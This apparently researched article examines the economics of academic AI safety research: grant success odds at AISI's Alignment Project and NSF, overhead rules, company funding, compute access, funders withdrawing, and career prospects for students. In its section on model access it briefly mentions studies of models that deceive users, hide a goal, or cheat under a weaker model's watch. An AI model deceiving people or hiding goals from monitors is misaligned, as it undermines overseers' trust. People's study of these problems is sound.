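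The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applicants, who each spent about four weeks improving their proposal with an AISI researcher, or "research sponsor". To avoid favouritism, the sponsors did not sit on the final panel. The funders chose 60 projects, 59% of the shortlist, so most of the competition was at the 1,200-word first-stage application. AISI gave no individual feedback to the roughly seven in eight applicants rejected at that stage, so newcomers could not learn whether the problem was their idea or their track record.

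The winners show that a group can get safety money while keeping its old methods. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system meant to be safe by design. These researchers are established, and AISI picked them to show the range of its portfolio, so they may not be typical. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 of the 42 countries won nothing.

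By then the total had grown to £27 million. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000.

In February, the UK government announced that a second round of *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), would open in summer 2026, but it did not. By August, AISI had written on the programme's page that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expects to run other academic grant programmes. A professor who had planned her move around the second round would have had to find another funder at short notice.

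### What are the odds?

Sixty awards from 800 applications is 7.5%. The true rate is slightly lower, since AISI received more than 800. If every application has the same chance *p* and the results are independent, the chance of at least one award from *n* applications is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each application has an independent 7.5% chance of success, a PI who submits three has about a 21% chance of winning at least one grant (1 − 0.925³), and a PI who submits ten has about a 54% chance. On that assumption, a PI might expect to win funding eventually if she keeps applying.

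The results of a professor's applications to different funders are unlikely to be independent. If one panel rejects her because she has no safety papers, the next will see the same CV and probably much of the same proposal. The funders also overlap, since Schmidt Sciences gives money to the Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy gave money to NSF's programme. The field is small, so few people are available to review for all of them.

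Suppose that a fifth of applicants are strong, with a 30% chance each time, and the other four fifths have a chance of just under 2%. The average is still 7.5%, but repeated applications now do much less for most people:

| Applicant | One application | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance | 7.5% | 21% | 54% |
| Strong fifth | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| Other four fifths | 1.9% | 6% | 17% |
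| Someone picked at random from the mixed group | 7.5% | 18% | 33% |

The split is invented, but a similar one must exist because reviewers don't choose at random. A PI who has failed three times has reason to suspect that she is in the larger group, and to change something before applying again, such as by adding a collaborator. Ten separate calls are also hard to find when most have closed. The Alignment Project let one person submit several distinct proposals, but the same reviewers could see them all.

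### How NSF compares

Granted's *AI Grant Success Rates by Agency* gives a 22% success rate for NSF's computing directorate in the 2024 fiscal year. The division that handles most AI research funded 317 of 2,122 proposals, or 15%. These figures are second-hand, from a company that sells grant-writing software, but they are in line with the 2025 rate across all of NSF. That rate was 19%, or 8,377 awards from 43,532 proposals, in figures that Monmouth University took from the agency's financial report.

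At a 15% success rate, a professor who submits the two Future CoRe proposals she is allowed each year has a 28% chance of at least one award. Adding one application at the Alignment Project's rate raises that to 33%. These figures again assume the outcomes are independent, so the real gain may be smaller. They also assume that a newcomer to the topic does as well as the average applicant, which is optimistic at either funder. Safety calls look more useful as an addition to ordinary grant applications than as a replacement for them.

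Zhang (2026), in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, reported in September that NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. In computing, Granted's *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026) counts 474 new grants by 19 August, compared with an average of 838 by that date in the 2021 to 2024 fiscal years. If researchers sent in as many proposals as in 2024 and the cut fell evenly, a 15% success rate would drop to about 8.5%, close to the Alignment Project's. This is a rough guess, because NSF may have caught up a little in the last weeks of its fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. Even so, an American PI who stays in her old field to keep her NSF funding has less to gain from staying than she did two years ago.

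Success rates also don't reflect how much work an application takes. Suppose the Alignment Project's first form takes two days, its full application takes 15, and an NSF proposal takes 20. Only one in eight Alignment Project applicants writes the full application, so the average applicant spends about four days. At a 7.5% success rate, that is roughly 50 days of writing per grant won, compared with about 90 days for the NSF at a 22% success rate and 130 at 15%. Under these guesses, the Alignment Project takes less writing time per award despite its lower success rate.

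The average Alignment Project award, about $570,000 at the exchange rate in the February announcements, is within the range of a typical Future CoRe grant, but winners have to spend it sooner.

### Speed, length and strings

New safety funders are known for deciding quickly, and some do. AISI planned to decide on Alignment Project applications eight to ten weeks after the September deadline, whereas NSF generally aims for six months. The list of Alignment Project winners wasn't published until February, though some applicants may have heard earlier. The Challenge Fund was no faster than an ordinary agency. Its first stage could take 12 weeks, revising the proposal four to six, and the final decision another 12, or about seven months in all.

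The grants are often short. AISI recommended four to six months for Alignment Project work that it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Applicants could budget for PhD students, but not for a whole four-year PhD. A PI can use this money to hire a postdoc or pay a current student for a year, but a new student needs other funding for the rest of the degree. AISI also preferred projects to start within two weeks of signing the agreement, which is easier for groups that already have people free, although it let new professors ask for a later start while they hired.

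Two terms matter more to applicants without tenure. The lead applicant's employment contract must last as long as the grant, which could exclude a postdoc whose contract ends in a year. AISI also terminates the agreement if the lead applicant changes university, whereas NSF often lets a grant move with its PI. An assistant professor who expects to be on the job market could therefore lose an AISI grant by moving.

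AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the group reports on its milestones, and the Challenge Fund normally paid at the end of the project. A large university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a small nonprofit partner may not be able to. Recipients also typically have monthly calls with their research sponsor. For a group new to safety, an hour a month with a specialist may be as useful as comments at a workshop.

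Some safety funders ask for very little reporting. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* includes a 2023 grant agreement that probably covered the Fast Grants. Under its terms, recipients email a short update each quarter and send in their papers at the end. OpenAI aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval.

Safety funders support a narrower range of topics than NSF's general computing programme. A PI can propose almost any good idea about machine learning to NSF, and if the project changes she can ask permission to redirect the grant. A safety funder has a list of problems it wants solved, so a group whose results lead away from those problems may have to choose between pursuing those results and getting funded again.

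### Why a university might not want the money

The usual objection to private funding is that it covers too little of a project's indirect costs. Federal funders pay these at a rate that each university negotiates in advance, while private funders usually pay far less. OpenAI limited them to 10% of direct costs, the money that goes to the project itself. *Our Indirect Costs Policy*, from the private science funder Astera, allows none unless the agreement says otherwise, and at most 10% of the total award.

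The British public funders' rates for overheads fall in between. The simplest option in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* is 20% of labour costs. ARIA's *eligible expenditure guidance* offers 25% of labour costs plus 5% of everything else. Both let an organisation claim more if it can justify its own calculation.

Take a project with direct costs of 450,000, in any currency, of which 400,000 goes on salaries:

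| Funder's rule | Indirect costs the university receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45,000 |
| Astera, if it agrees to pay any | Up to 50,000 |
| AISI, simplest option | 80,000 |
| ARIA, simplest option | 102,500 |
| A US federal grant at an assumed rate of 55% | 247,500 |

The last line somewhat overstates the difference, because federal rates exclude costs such as tuition and large equipment. The university still gets several times as much from a federal grant as from OpenAI for hosting the same research group.

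University administrators say that even federal rates don't cover their costs. COGR, an association of US research universities, points out that the government has fixed the administrative part at 26% since 1991. Administrators therefore see a large grant with 10% indirect costs as a commitment to subsidise someone's research. Some universities refuse such a grant, ask the department to make up the difference, or require the dean to sign a waiver. Others accept any published limit that a funder applies to all grantees.

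The PI, by contrast, benefits from a low overhead rate. If a funder offers a fixed $1 million, she has about $909,000 for research at a 10% rate and $645,000 at 55%. She should talk to the university's research office before applying, as OpenAI advised its applicants to do. If she waits until she has won the grant, she will have much less bargaining power, because the funder won't change its rules for her.

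OpenAI said it would usually pay universities through gifts, which come with few conditions. Universities tend to charge little or no indirect costs on gifts. In a tenure file, though, a gift may look less like a competitive award, and a dean who tracks indirect costs will see that it brought in almost none. A candidate can show how competitive the gift was by stating in the file how many people applied and who reviewed the applications.

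### Does company money compromise the research?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. These companies build or sell the systems that the research is about. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more of them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

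It is believable that OpenAI did not influence the first round, because applications had closed five months before its contribution became public and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the process. But the fund's rules leave room for influence. According to AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. A company could shape the field without rejecting anyone, by paying for the projects it finds useful so that, over the years, more researchers would work on those.

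Self-censorship is harder to see, because a PI who wants her company grant renewed may, without being asked, avoid a project that would embarrass the company. Reviews of drug trials have found that company-sponsored studies reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. Safety research has no comparable body of evidence, and its incentives are less direct, because a company may want to hear about a flaw in its model before its customers do. Even so, readers are likely to ask about the funding when a professor publishes favourable findings about her funder's system.

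Publication rights matter more for tenure, and OpenAI's rule was clearer than AISI's. OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public. In AISI's Alignment Project, any restrictions depended on the funder and the project, and AISI advised applicants to check before sharing results. An untenured professor should get the publication terms in writing before she signs, because a paper she can't publish won't help her tenure case.

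Having several funders gives a research group some protection. Its principal investigator can afford to lose a company that pays for a fifth of the group's work, but neither she nor the people whose jobs depend on her can afford to lose one that pays for nearly all of it.

### Computing and access to models

Funders and companies also give in-kind support, mostly as computing time or prepaid credits for a cloud service or a company's model. According to CIFAR, the Alignment Project had up to £5 million of cloud credits from Amazon. Shared equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each.

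Assuming a high-end AI chip costs £2 an hour, £83,000 in computing credits would rent an eight-chip machine for about seven months. That is a lot for a university group and enough to retrain moderately large models many times on new data, but far too little to build a frontier model. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024, about 740 times as many as the credits would buy.

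What a group can study depends even more on the kind of access it has to a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, look inside it and change it. Companies keep the weights of most frontier models private. Outsiders send text to these models over the internet and get answers back, and a company's credits usually pay for this kind of access.

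The group in the earlier example could build its lie detector with an open-weight model, because the detector reads the model's internal activity. The group could also train a model to hide a goal and then test whether other methods find it. Most interpretability work needs access to a model's weights, as do studies of how training changes a model's behaviour.

With credits for a closed model, the same group could test whether the model deceives users in invented situations, or whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one cheating, but it could not find out why. The company may also update or withdraw the model before the paper comes out, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

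Neither kind of access is enough to study some of the questions that worry safety researchers most. Universities can't normally watch a frontier model during training, test a version without its safeguards, or see how a company's own staff use it. AISI says its own staff have priority access to top models, but it doesn't promise universities the same in its grant terms. A professor who wants to work on these questions may need a company collaborator, which again raises the problems of independence and permission to publish.

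A finding from an open-weight model may also fail to hold for the frontier models that funders care about, since open-weight models generally lag behind the best closed ones. Groups often develop a method on open models and then check what they can on a closed one, which needs only modest API credits. This also suits a group in its first year of safety work, because a few thousand pounds' worth of experiments can show whether the idea is worth a grant application.

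Compute credits can't pay students, and they often expire. AISI's cost rules also exclude equipment meant mainly for use after the project, so a group can't use the grant to build its own computing cluster. A PI with £80,000 in credits and nobody free to run the experiments would be better off with £40,000 in cash.

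## What happens when a safety grant ends?

When a safety grant ends, the PI usually has to look for the next one elsewhere, because most AI safety programmes have closed after one or two rounds. Funders seldom stop a grant early, though both private and federal funders have done it.

### What a PI has to show

NSF offered its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards as standard grants, which commit the agency to a fixed sum for a fixed period and nothing afterwards. A renewal proposal competes with everyone else's. The PI has to support it with results from the last award, and a group that has just moved into safety may have few.

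Suppose a grant lasts two years. If the agency takes six months to decide on a proposal and a new award takes another three to start, a PI who wants no gap in funding has to apply by month 15. In the invented case of the deception paper, the group needed a year to get from first submission to acceptance, so she might apply with a single paper still under review. If the panel rejects her proposal in month 21 and she reapplies in month 24, the new money arrives in month 33 at the earliest, nine months after the old grant ends.

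Reviewers also look at what happened to the people on the grant. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, an NSF-funded physics institute, recently won funding for a second phase. Granted AI, a grant-software company, says the institute's evidence was mostly about people: eight postdocs trained, three of them now in faculty posts, and 20 doctorates since 2021. The institute was renewed even though its second phase shifts from using machine learning in physics to using physics to understand AI.

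A good record with students doesn't guarantee renewal, though. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* covers AI2ES, a weather and climate institute that had about $20 million from NSF over five years. At just one of its seven universities, roughly 50 students took part and gave over 100 presentations as first authors. NSF didn't renew the funding in 2025 and gave no reason in its statement to FedScoop. Neither institute works on AI safety, and both had far larger grants than a typical lab.

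Foundations can renew a grant without an open competition. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $1.5 million over three years for Percy Liang's work on safety and alignment, after supporting him in 2017. It hoped to speed up technical progress and help build a pipeline of younger researchers, according to the funder's text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. This route is easier for a PI whom the foundation already knows, but a good record may not help her at all if the foundation loses interest in her subject.

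### Two years of money for a five-year PhD

A two-year grant covers 40% of a five-year PhD, or 35% of the 5.7 years that the median US computer science doctorate takes. Most departments admit students only once a year. If a grant starts in January and the new student arrives in September, the remaining 16 months of funding cover 27% of a five-year PhD. Putting a current student on the grant avoids losing those eight months.

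Say a student costs a grant $100,000 a year, including stipend, tuition, travel and indirect costs. A $200,000 award then leaves $300,000 to find. One way to cover the whole degree would be:

| Year | Who pays | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The department, or the PI's start-up money | Little, since much of the year goes on courses |
| 2 and 3 | The safety grant | Full-time research |
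| 4 | The department, for teaching | About 20 hours a week less for research in term |
| 5 | Another of the PI's grants | The work has to fit that grant's subject |

Teaching is the most common fallback in American departments for students who lose their grant funding. At 20 hours a week for two 15-week terms, it takes 600 hours, about a third of a working year, just when the student should be finishing the main papers of the thesis. Large computer science departments need many teaching assistants and can usually find the student a place, but small ones may not be able to.

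Some universities also have bridge funds for PIs between grants. These tend to be small, one-time awards, often given only if a rejected proposal had good reviews and the PI will resubmit it. Another option is a no-cost extension, which gives a grantee more time to spend the remaining money. AI2ES has a one-year extension. Extensions add no money, so they only help groups that have spent slowly.

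The student could also move to another grant, but only if the PI has one. A PI who kept some vision work alongside safety can pay a safety student from a vision grant for a year, though the student would have to write a chapter on vision. This isn't possible if the PI moved the whole group and has no old grant left. Postdocs are in a worse position than students, because departments have less teaching to offer them and their contracts simply end. A PI who expects a funding gap will probably let a postdoc's contract lapse before she asks a student to leave.

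### The NSF programme after its two deadlines

The main American programme for safety research took proposals in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. This does not appear to have been a political decision, because NSF planned two rounds from the start, well before the change of administration in 2025. The original call limited each investigator to two awards "through the life of this program (FY 2023 – FY 2024)".

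NSF's programme page doesn't give the total number of projects funded in the two rounds. The 11 first-round projects used just over half of the $20 million, at about $1 million each, so the rest would have paid for roughly nine more, or about 20 in all. A search of NSF's awards would probably return more than 20 entries, because universities that share a project often hold separate awards.

The grants are now starting to run out. A three-year project that began in autumn 2023 should have ended by now, unless it got an extension. FindGrants, a listing site, gives what appears to be an end date of 31 July 2027 for one first-round project. CPS-VO, a website for research on machines under computer control, lists two second-round awards that run from October 2024 to September 2027. One went to a tenure-track assistant professor at Purdue. The last four-year projects could continue until about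 autumn 2028.

The amounts per group are modest. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a professor who received $400,000 over three years, or about $133,000 a year. At the invented cost above, that pays for one student with a little left over, so when the money ends the professor needs to place only one person elsewhere.

Nothing has directly replaced the safety programme. Granted AI lists an NSF security programme that takes proposals twice a year and pays up to $1.2 million over four years for work that includes attacks on AI systems. But NSF excluded defence against adversaries from the safety programme, so that programme's grantees would have to change subject again to apply. NSF's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service* now also covers the security and resilience of AI systems, but it mainly funds scholarships. Grantees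 can propose safety work to NSF's general computing programme, where it competes with every other subject.

Most of the programme's grantees can probably cope when their funding ends. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of the investigators in Philadelphia in February 2025. Most of them came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, the field that covers self-driving cars and power grids. Two of the first grantees, at the University of Pennsylvania, planned to test their ideas on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). These researchers hardly left their old field, so they can go back to its funders. A vision group that had moved to studying deception in language models would not have that option.

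Alur and colleagues argue that government should fund academic safety research because companies struggle to profit from safety and so give it lower priority. That seems right for robots and power grids. The argument is weaker for language models because the leading AI companies have their own safety teams, although they choose which safety questions to study for their own reasons.

### Funders that withdrew

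The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and quickly became a large funder of AI safety. Its staff resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

FTX's bankruptcy also put at risk money that grantees had already received. US bankruptcy law lets the people managing a failed company's estate try to recover certain payments from the two years before the filing. Gifts are exposed because the company got nothing of value in return. A group that had spent its grant on a postdoc's salary could, in principle, have received a demand for the whole sum. FTX's estate invited recipients to return donations voluntarily and investigated $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2023 Stanford University agreed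 to return its FTX gifts, which it said were mostly for pandemic research.

Little has been published about what happened to university safety groups after FTX collapsed. If a grant had to be returned, a PI wouldn't normally owe the money herself, because the university is usually the legal recipient, but her department could still take it out of her lab's accounts. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse, so some of them could apply for new funding within weeks.

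The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team did much less damage to its grantees. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. By then it had chosen the recipients of its Fast Grants. OpenAI aimed to pay soon after approval, so they probably kept their money, and none seems to have complained publicly of losing it. But they lost the people who had picked them and might have argued for a second grant, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have run the scheme again. OpenAI's later gift, described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, went into the Alignment Project's pooled fund, where a reorganisation at OpenAI should affect grantees less.

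On 25 February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund while applicants were still waiting for decisions. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed on 6 February, had invited work on, among other things, whether models are truthful and can explain their own answers. Universities could apply, and the foundation planned to give $8 million to $10 million in total, typically $100,000 to $1 million a project. It would still review the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had planned.

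Some academics probably lost a fair chance at an award because of that announcement, though nobody lost an award they already had. The foundation said it wouldn't usually give feedback on rejected proposals, so a PI it turned down couldn't tell whether the reason was a weak idea or a smaller budget. The winners' projects last between six months and two years, and they won't be able to return to the fund for more money.

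### What happened to federal money

Governments started to avoid the word "safety" in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names are a poor guide to which research gets funded. The British institute opened the Alignment Project five months after its renaming. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, and gave NSF a part in it. An American PI may do better to describe her work in those terms, but the plan itself didn't provide any grants.

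Federal science budgets came under much more direct pressure. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. By September 2025, the House committee had proposed $7.0 billion and the Senate bill $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress settled on $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4%. The American Institute of Physics reports that the final bill also kept the research account flat and barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the president signed the package in January.

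The enacted budget protected NSF's total funding, but the number of new grants had still fallen by more than 40% by September. A PI whose safety grant ends this autumn is therefore less likely to win a new NSF grant than the budget total would suggest. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October, the White House proposed cutting $4.8 billion and House Republicans proposed cutting about $1.75 billion, according to PureSource News. Congress rejected a White House request of about the same size a year earlier.

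NSF also cancelled grants that were already running. Granted AI counts 1,752 terminations in 2025, worth $1.4 billion, including $888 million from the education directorate. The agency's targets in the social sciences included research on misinformation, online harms and polarisation. Granted AI says officials checked the abstracts of active awards against new policy, without scientific review. The company sells help with grant applications, so it has some incentive to make the process look risky.

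No known termination targeted AI safety, but a computing group that studies whether language models spread false claims might reasonably hesitate to put "misinformation" in an abstract. The government can also suspend a grant over a dispute unrelated to its subject. In the summer of 2025 it suspended about 300 NSF grants at UCLA over allegations of antisemitism on campus, and in August a federal judge ordered NSF to restore them. UCLA shares one of the 11 first-round safety projects, but it isn't clear whether that grant was suspended.

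### How far does the field depend on one philanthropy?

Coefficient Giving is the funder whose withdrawal would do the most damage. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, reports that the philanthropy has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, including universities. That is about ten times the size of NSF's safety programme, which Coefficient Giving partly funded, though the comparison is rough because the $205 million also pays for work that isn't technical research. Much of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so a good deal of the field depends on one couple's priorities and wealth.

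When FTX collapsed, a larger funder picked up some of its grantees. If Coefficient Giving changed its mind about AI safety, as it did about forecasting, there would be no funder of similar size to do the same. Many groups would also seek bridge funding in the same few months from the same short list of other donors.

More of Coefficient Giving's money is now going to very large nonprofits. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, which had been set up the month before to work on aligning AI. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from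 the first conversation.

At the average Alignment Project award of about $570,000, the full $160 million would pay for about 280 university projects. Universities didn't necessarily lose 280 projects, because the philanthropy might have kept the money or given it to another nonprofit. But the grant suggests that the philanthropy thinks the kind of nonprofit it funded can work fast enough. Resolution expects good research to continue "at academic speed" in universities, but argues that this won't be enough because AI companies are moving too quickly. An officer reviewing a professor's grant for renewal could share that view.

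Resolution may also compete with universities for people, since it offers pay well above academic norms. Some of its money could go back to universities, because its base grant includes a small budget for outside research. A PI could apply for that money one day, but it would originally come from the same philanthropy. Resolution is itself an extreme case of dependence, since Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

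The best reply to these worries is that governments and AI companies have joined foundations in funding the field since 2023, some of them through the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund, and groups can combine several sources. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution also expects large new sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

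This growth makes a repeat of November 2022 less likely to ruin a group, since more funders could step in. Several of them could still cut back at once, though. Much of the current and expected private money comes from fortunes in technology companies, so a fall in AI shares would shrink many of these donors' budgets together. Public money would be the natural protection against that, but the main American programme and the Alignment Project have both closed.

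### Is a federal grant safer?

Few NSF grantees lost a grant while it was running, even in 2025, when NSF terminated 1,752 grants. NSF made 8,377 awards that year. If that number is typical and awards last three and a half years on average, about 29,000 were active at once, and about 6% of them were terminated. The rate in computing was probably lower, since education grants accounted for well over half of the money lost.

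PIs are now more likely to reach the end of a grant without a new one. Suppose a PI sends NSF's computing programme two proposals a year during the last two years of a grant. If each proposal has an independent 15% chance of success, she has a 48% chance of winning at least one grant. If this year's rate is nearer 8.5%, her chance falls to 30%. An academic who stays in computer vision faces the same odds, so much of the funding risk of moving into safety comes with running any grant-funded group.

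The main advantage of a federal grant is that the programme usually accepts proposals again. A PI whose NSF proposal is rejected can read the reviews, revise it and resubmit it to a programme that funds the same subject. After a one-off call for safety proposals, she has to start again with a funder that wants something slightly different.

Private grants have an advantage when the funder pays early. The university keeps a gift it has already received even if the donor changes its mind, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's grantees, and only something like the FTX bankruptcy puts the money at risk. An agency that pays in instalments or after each milestone can stop paying. A PI who receives $300,000 in advance and spends it over three years has three years' warning that the money will run out, whereas many of the NSF grantees who lost their awards in 2025 already had students working on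 them.

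## What jobs can students and postdocs from a safety group expect?

Most students and postdocs on safety grants can expect to find work when they leave, because companies hire most people with computing doctorates. A job in AI safety is less certain, since many more people want to enter the field than its training programmes and employers accept. Faculty posts are scarce for everyone, and particularly hard to get for someone who has just changed topic. Nobody appears to have published placement figures for university safety groups, so the evidence comes from surveys of all computing graduates, data on the alumni of one training programme, and job adverts.

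### Where computing doctorates lead

The first destinations of people who earned US computing doctorates in 2024–25 appear in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its yearly Taulbee Survey of North American departments:

| First destination | Share of graduates whose destination is known |
|---|---|
| Industry | 61.7% |
| Academia | 32.2% |
| Government | 2.9% |
| Self-employment or other work | 2.4% |
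| Unemployed | 0.7% |

Departments didn't know what had become of 578 of the 2,093 graduates. They probably hear more from people who found good jobs, so the true unemployment rate is likely higher than 0.7%.

Among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. The shift towards postdocs that NCSES recorded for 2024 may have been short-lived.

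AI graduates seem even more likely to join companies. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of people with AI-related doctorates did so in 2023, compared with 60.0% across the 63 computing departments. Neither source separates safety from other AI research. But a student who has spent four years testing language models for deception knows how to train, run and measure them, and many employers will pay for those skills whatever the thesis is about.

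### A student who joined for the old topic

Suppose a student joined a computer vision group in autumn 2024, and her adviser is now moving the group into safety. If she finishes in the median time, she has about three and a half years left. Learning the new field and getting a first paper accepted could take 18 months, which would leave about two years for the rest of the thesis. A student in her fourth year would have far less time.

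A student whose group moves into safety partway through her PhD should have much the same prospects in industry, because a company that wants machine learning skills is unlikely to mind a thesis with two chapters on vision and two on safety. She will compete for safety jobs with people who chose the subject earlier. The mixture could hurt her in academia, where hiring committees may have the same doubts as tenure committees about a record split between two fields. Most graduates don't stay in academia, but many second-year students don't yet know whether they will want to.

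She could finish the vision thesis instead. Her adviser would be supervising work that the group has abandoned, perhaps without a grant to pay for it, and newer students would know little about it. This seems tolerable for a student with one chapter left, but not for one with three.

A student could lose more from finishing the doctorate late than from the change of subject. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who would otherwise have taken such a job loses about four fifths of that salary for each extra year in the doctorate. Few graduates get jobs that well paid, but the loss is also substantial at ordinary technology salaries.

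Her year group is also large. The 63 departments took in about 1,700 computer science doctoral students in 2024, close to the record set in 2021. Many of them will be looking for the same jobs in 2030.

### A new student recruited for safety

A student who joins a safety group this autumn and takes the median time will finish her doctorate in about 2032. She may face fewer competitors for jobs, because the number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. She has time to build a record in one subject. Her possible employers include safety teams at AI companies, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and universities.

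The closest thing to placement data for these students and postdocs comes from MATS, the main mentoring programme for new safety researchers. It pairs about 120 fellows in each cohort with researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruitment post, reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, so over four in ten had jobs at such organisations. MATS now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The figure may be lower only because it includes recent alumni who are still studying or looking for work.

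These figures are an optimistic guide to what a university group can achieve, because MATS chooses its fellows from a large pool and many would have done well anyway. The breakdown by type of employer is unreliable. In 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni and got 123 replies, which it suspects came mostly from the more successful ones. The survey table puts 94% of respondents from the latest cohort at safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain errors. MATS's summary of the same survey gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations.

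Thirty-two respondents said MATS had helped them gain research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A university group can teach the skills over five years, and a doctorate strengthens a CV, but a PI who is new to safety can help less with connections and references.

Competition for places is intense. MATS made about 120 offers for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, or one for every 18 applicants. The most quoted figure, Transformer's twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years, exaggerates how fast applications are growing now. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications nearly doubled between the sixth and tenth cohorts, from 1,184 to 2,210. Both claims could be true, because the programme was new in 2022 and a twentyfold rise by 2025 would need only about 70 applicants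 at the start.

The supply of trained people is growing too. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a move from two cohorts a year to three. If each cohort stays at about 120 fellows, MATS alone will train about 360 people a year, or over 1,800 before this autumn's new doctoral students start looking for jobs. Hiring would have to grow quickly to employ them all.

Safety organisations also describe receiving hundreds of applications for a single post, yet they leave some posts open for months. They seem to have enough interested applicants but too few with proven research ability. That should favour someone with a doctorate and several papers, although 28% of applicants to the ninth MATS cohort, or about 360 people, also had doctoral-level education.

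### A postdoc who switches a year before applying

Suppose a vision postdoc moved into safety last autumn and is now applying for faculty posts with a list of vision papers and one safety paper still under review. A committee could see her as a strong vision researcher with a new interest, or as a safety researcher with almost no record. Her research statement gives her some influence over which view they take, but she can't add papers.

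According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303. The survey counted about 2,200 new computing doctorates in the same period, and applicants also included people from earlier years and other countries, so most new PhDs will never become professors at these universities. A postdoc was the most common previous job among the 218 new assistant professors whose previous job is known, at 38%, while 34% came from other universities and 17% straight from a PhD.

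Posts most often went unfilled because candidates turned down the offer. Departments can have unfilled posts and still be selective, because they often compete for the same few people. A candidate with an unclear file is less likely to be one of them.

Universities advertise faculty jobs in AI safety, though usually as one subject among several or under a related name. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML*, online in September 2026, lists "the interpretability and controllability of AI systems" among many possible areas. *Tenure Track Faculty*, a 2025–26 advert from Johns Hopkins University's Whiting School of Engineering, includes a cluster on the security and safety of autonomous systems. In Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, a post that started in September 2026, "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" covers attacks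 on AI, bot detection and robust systems.

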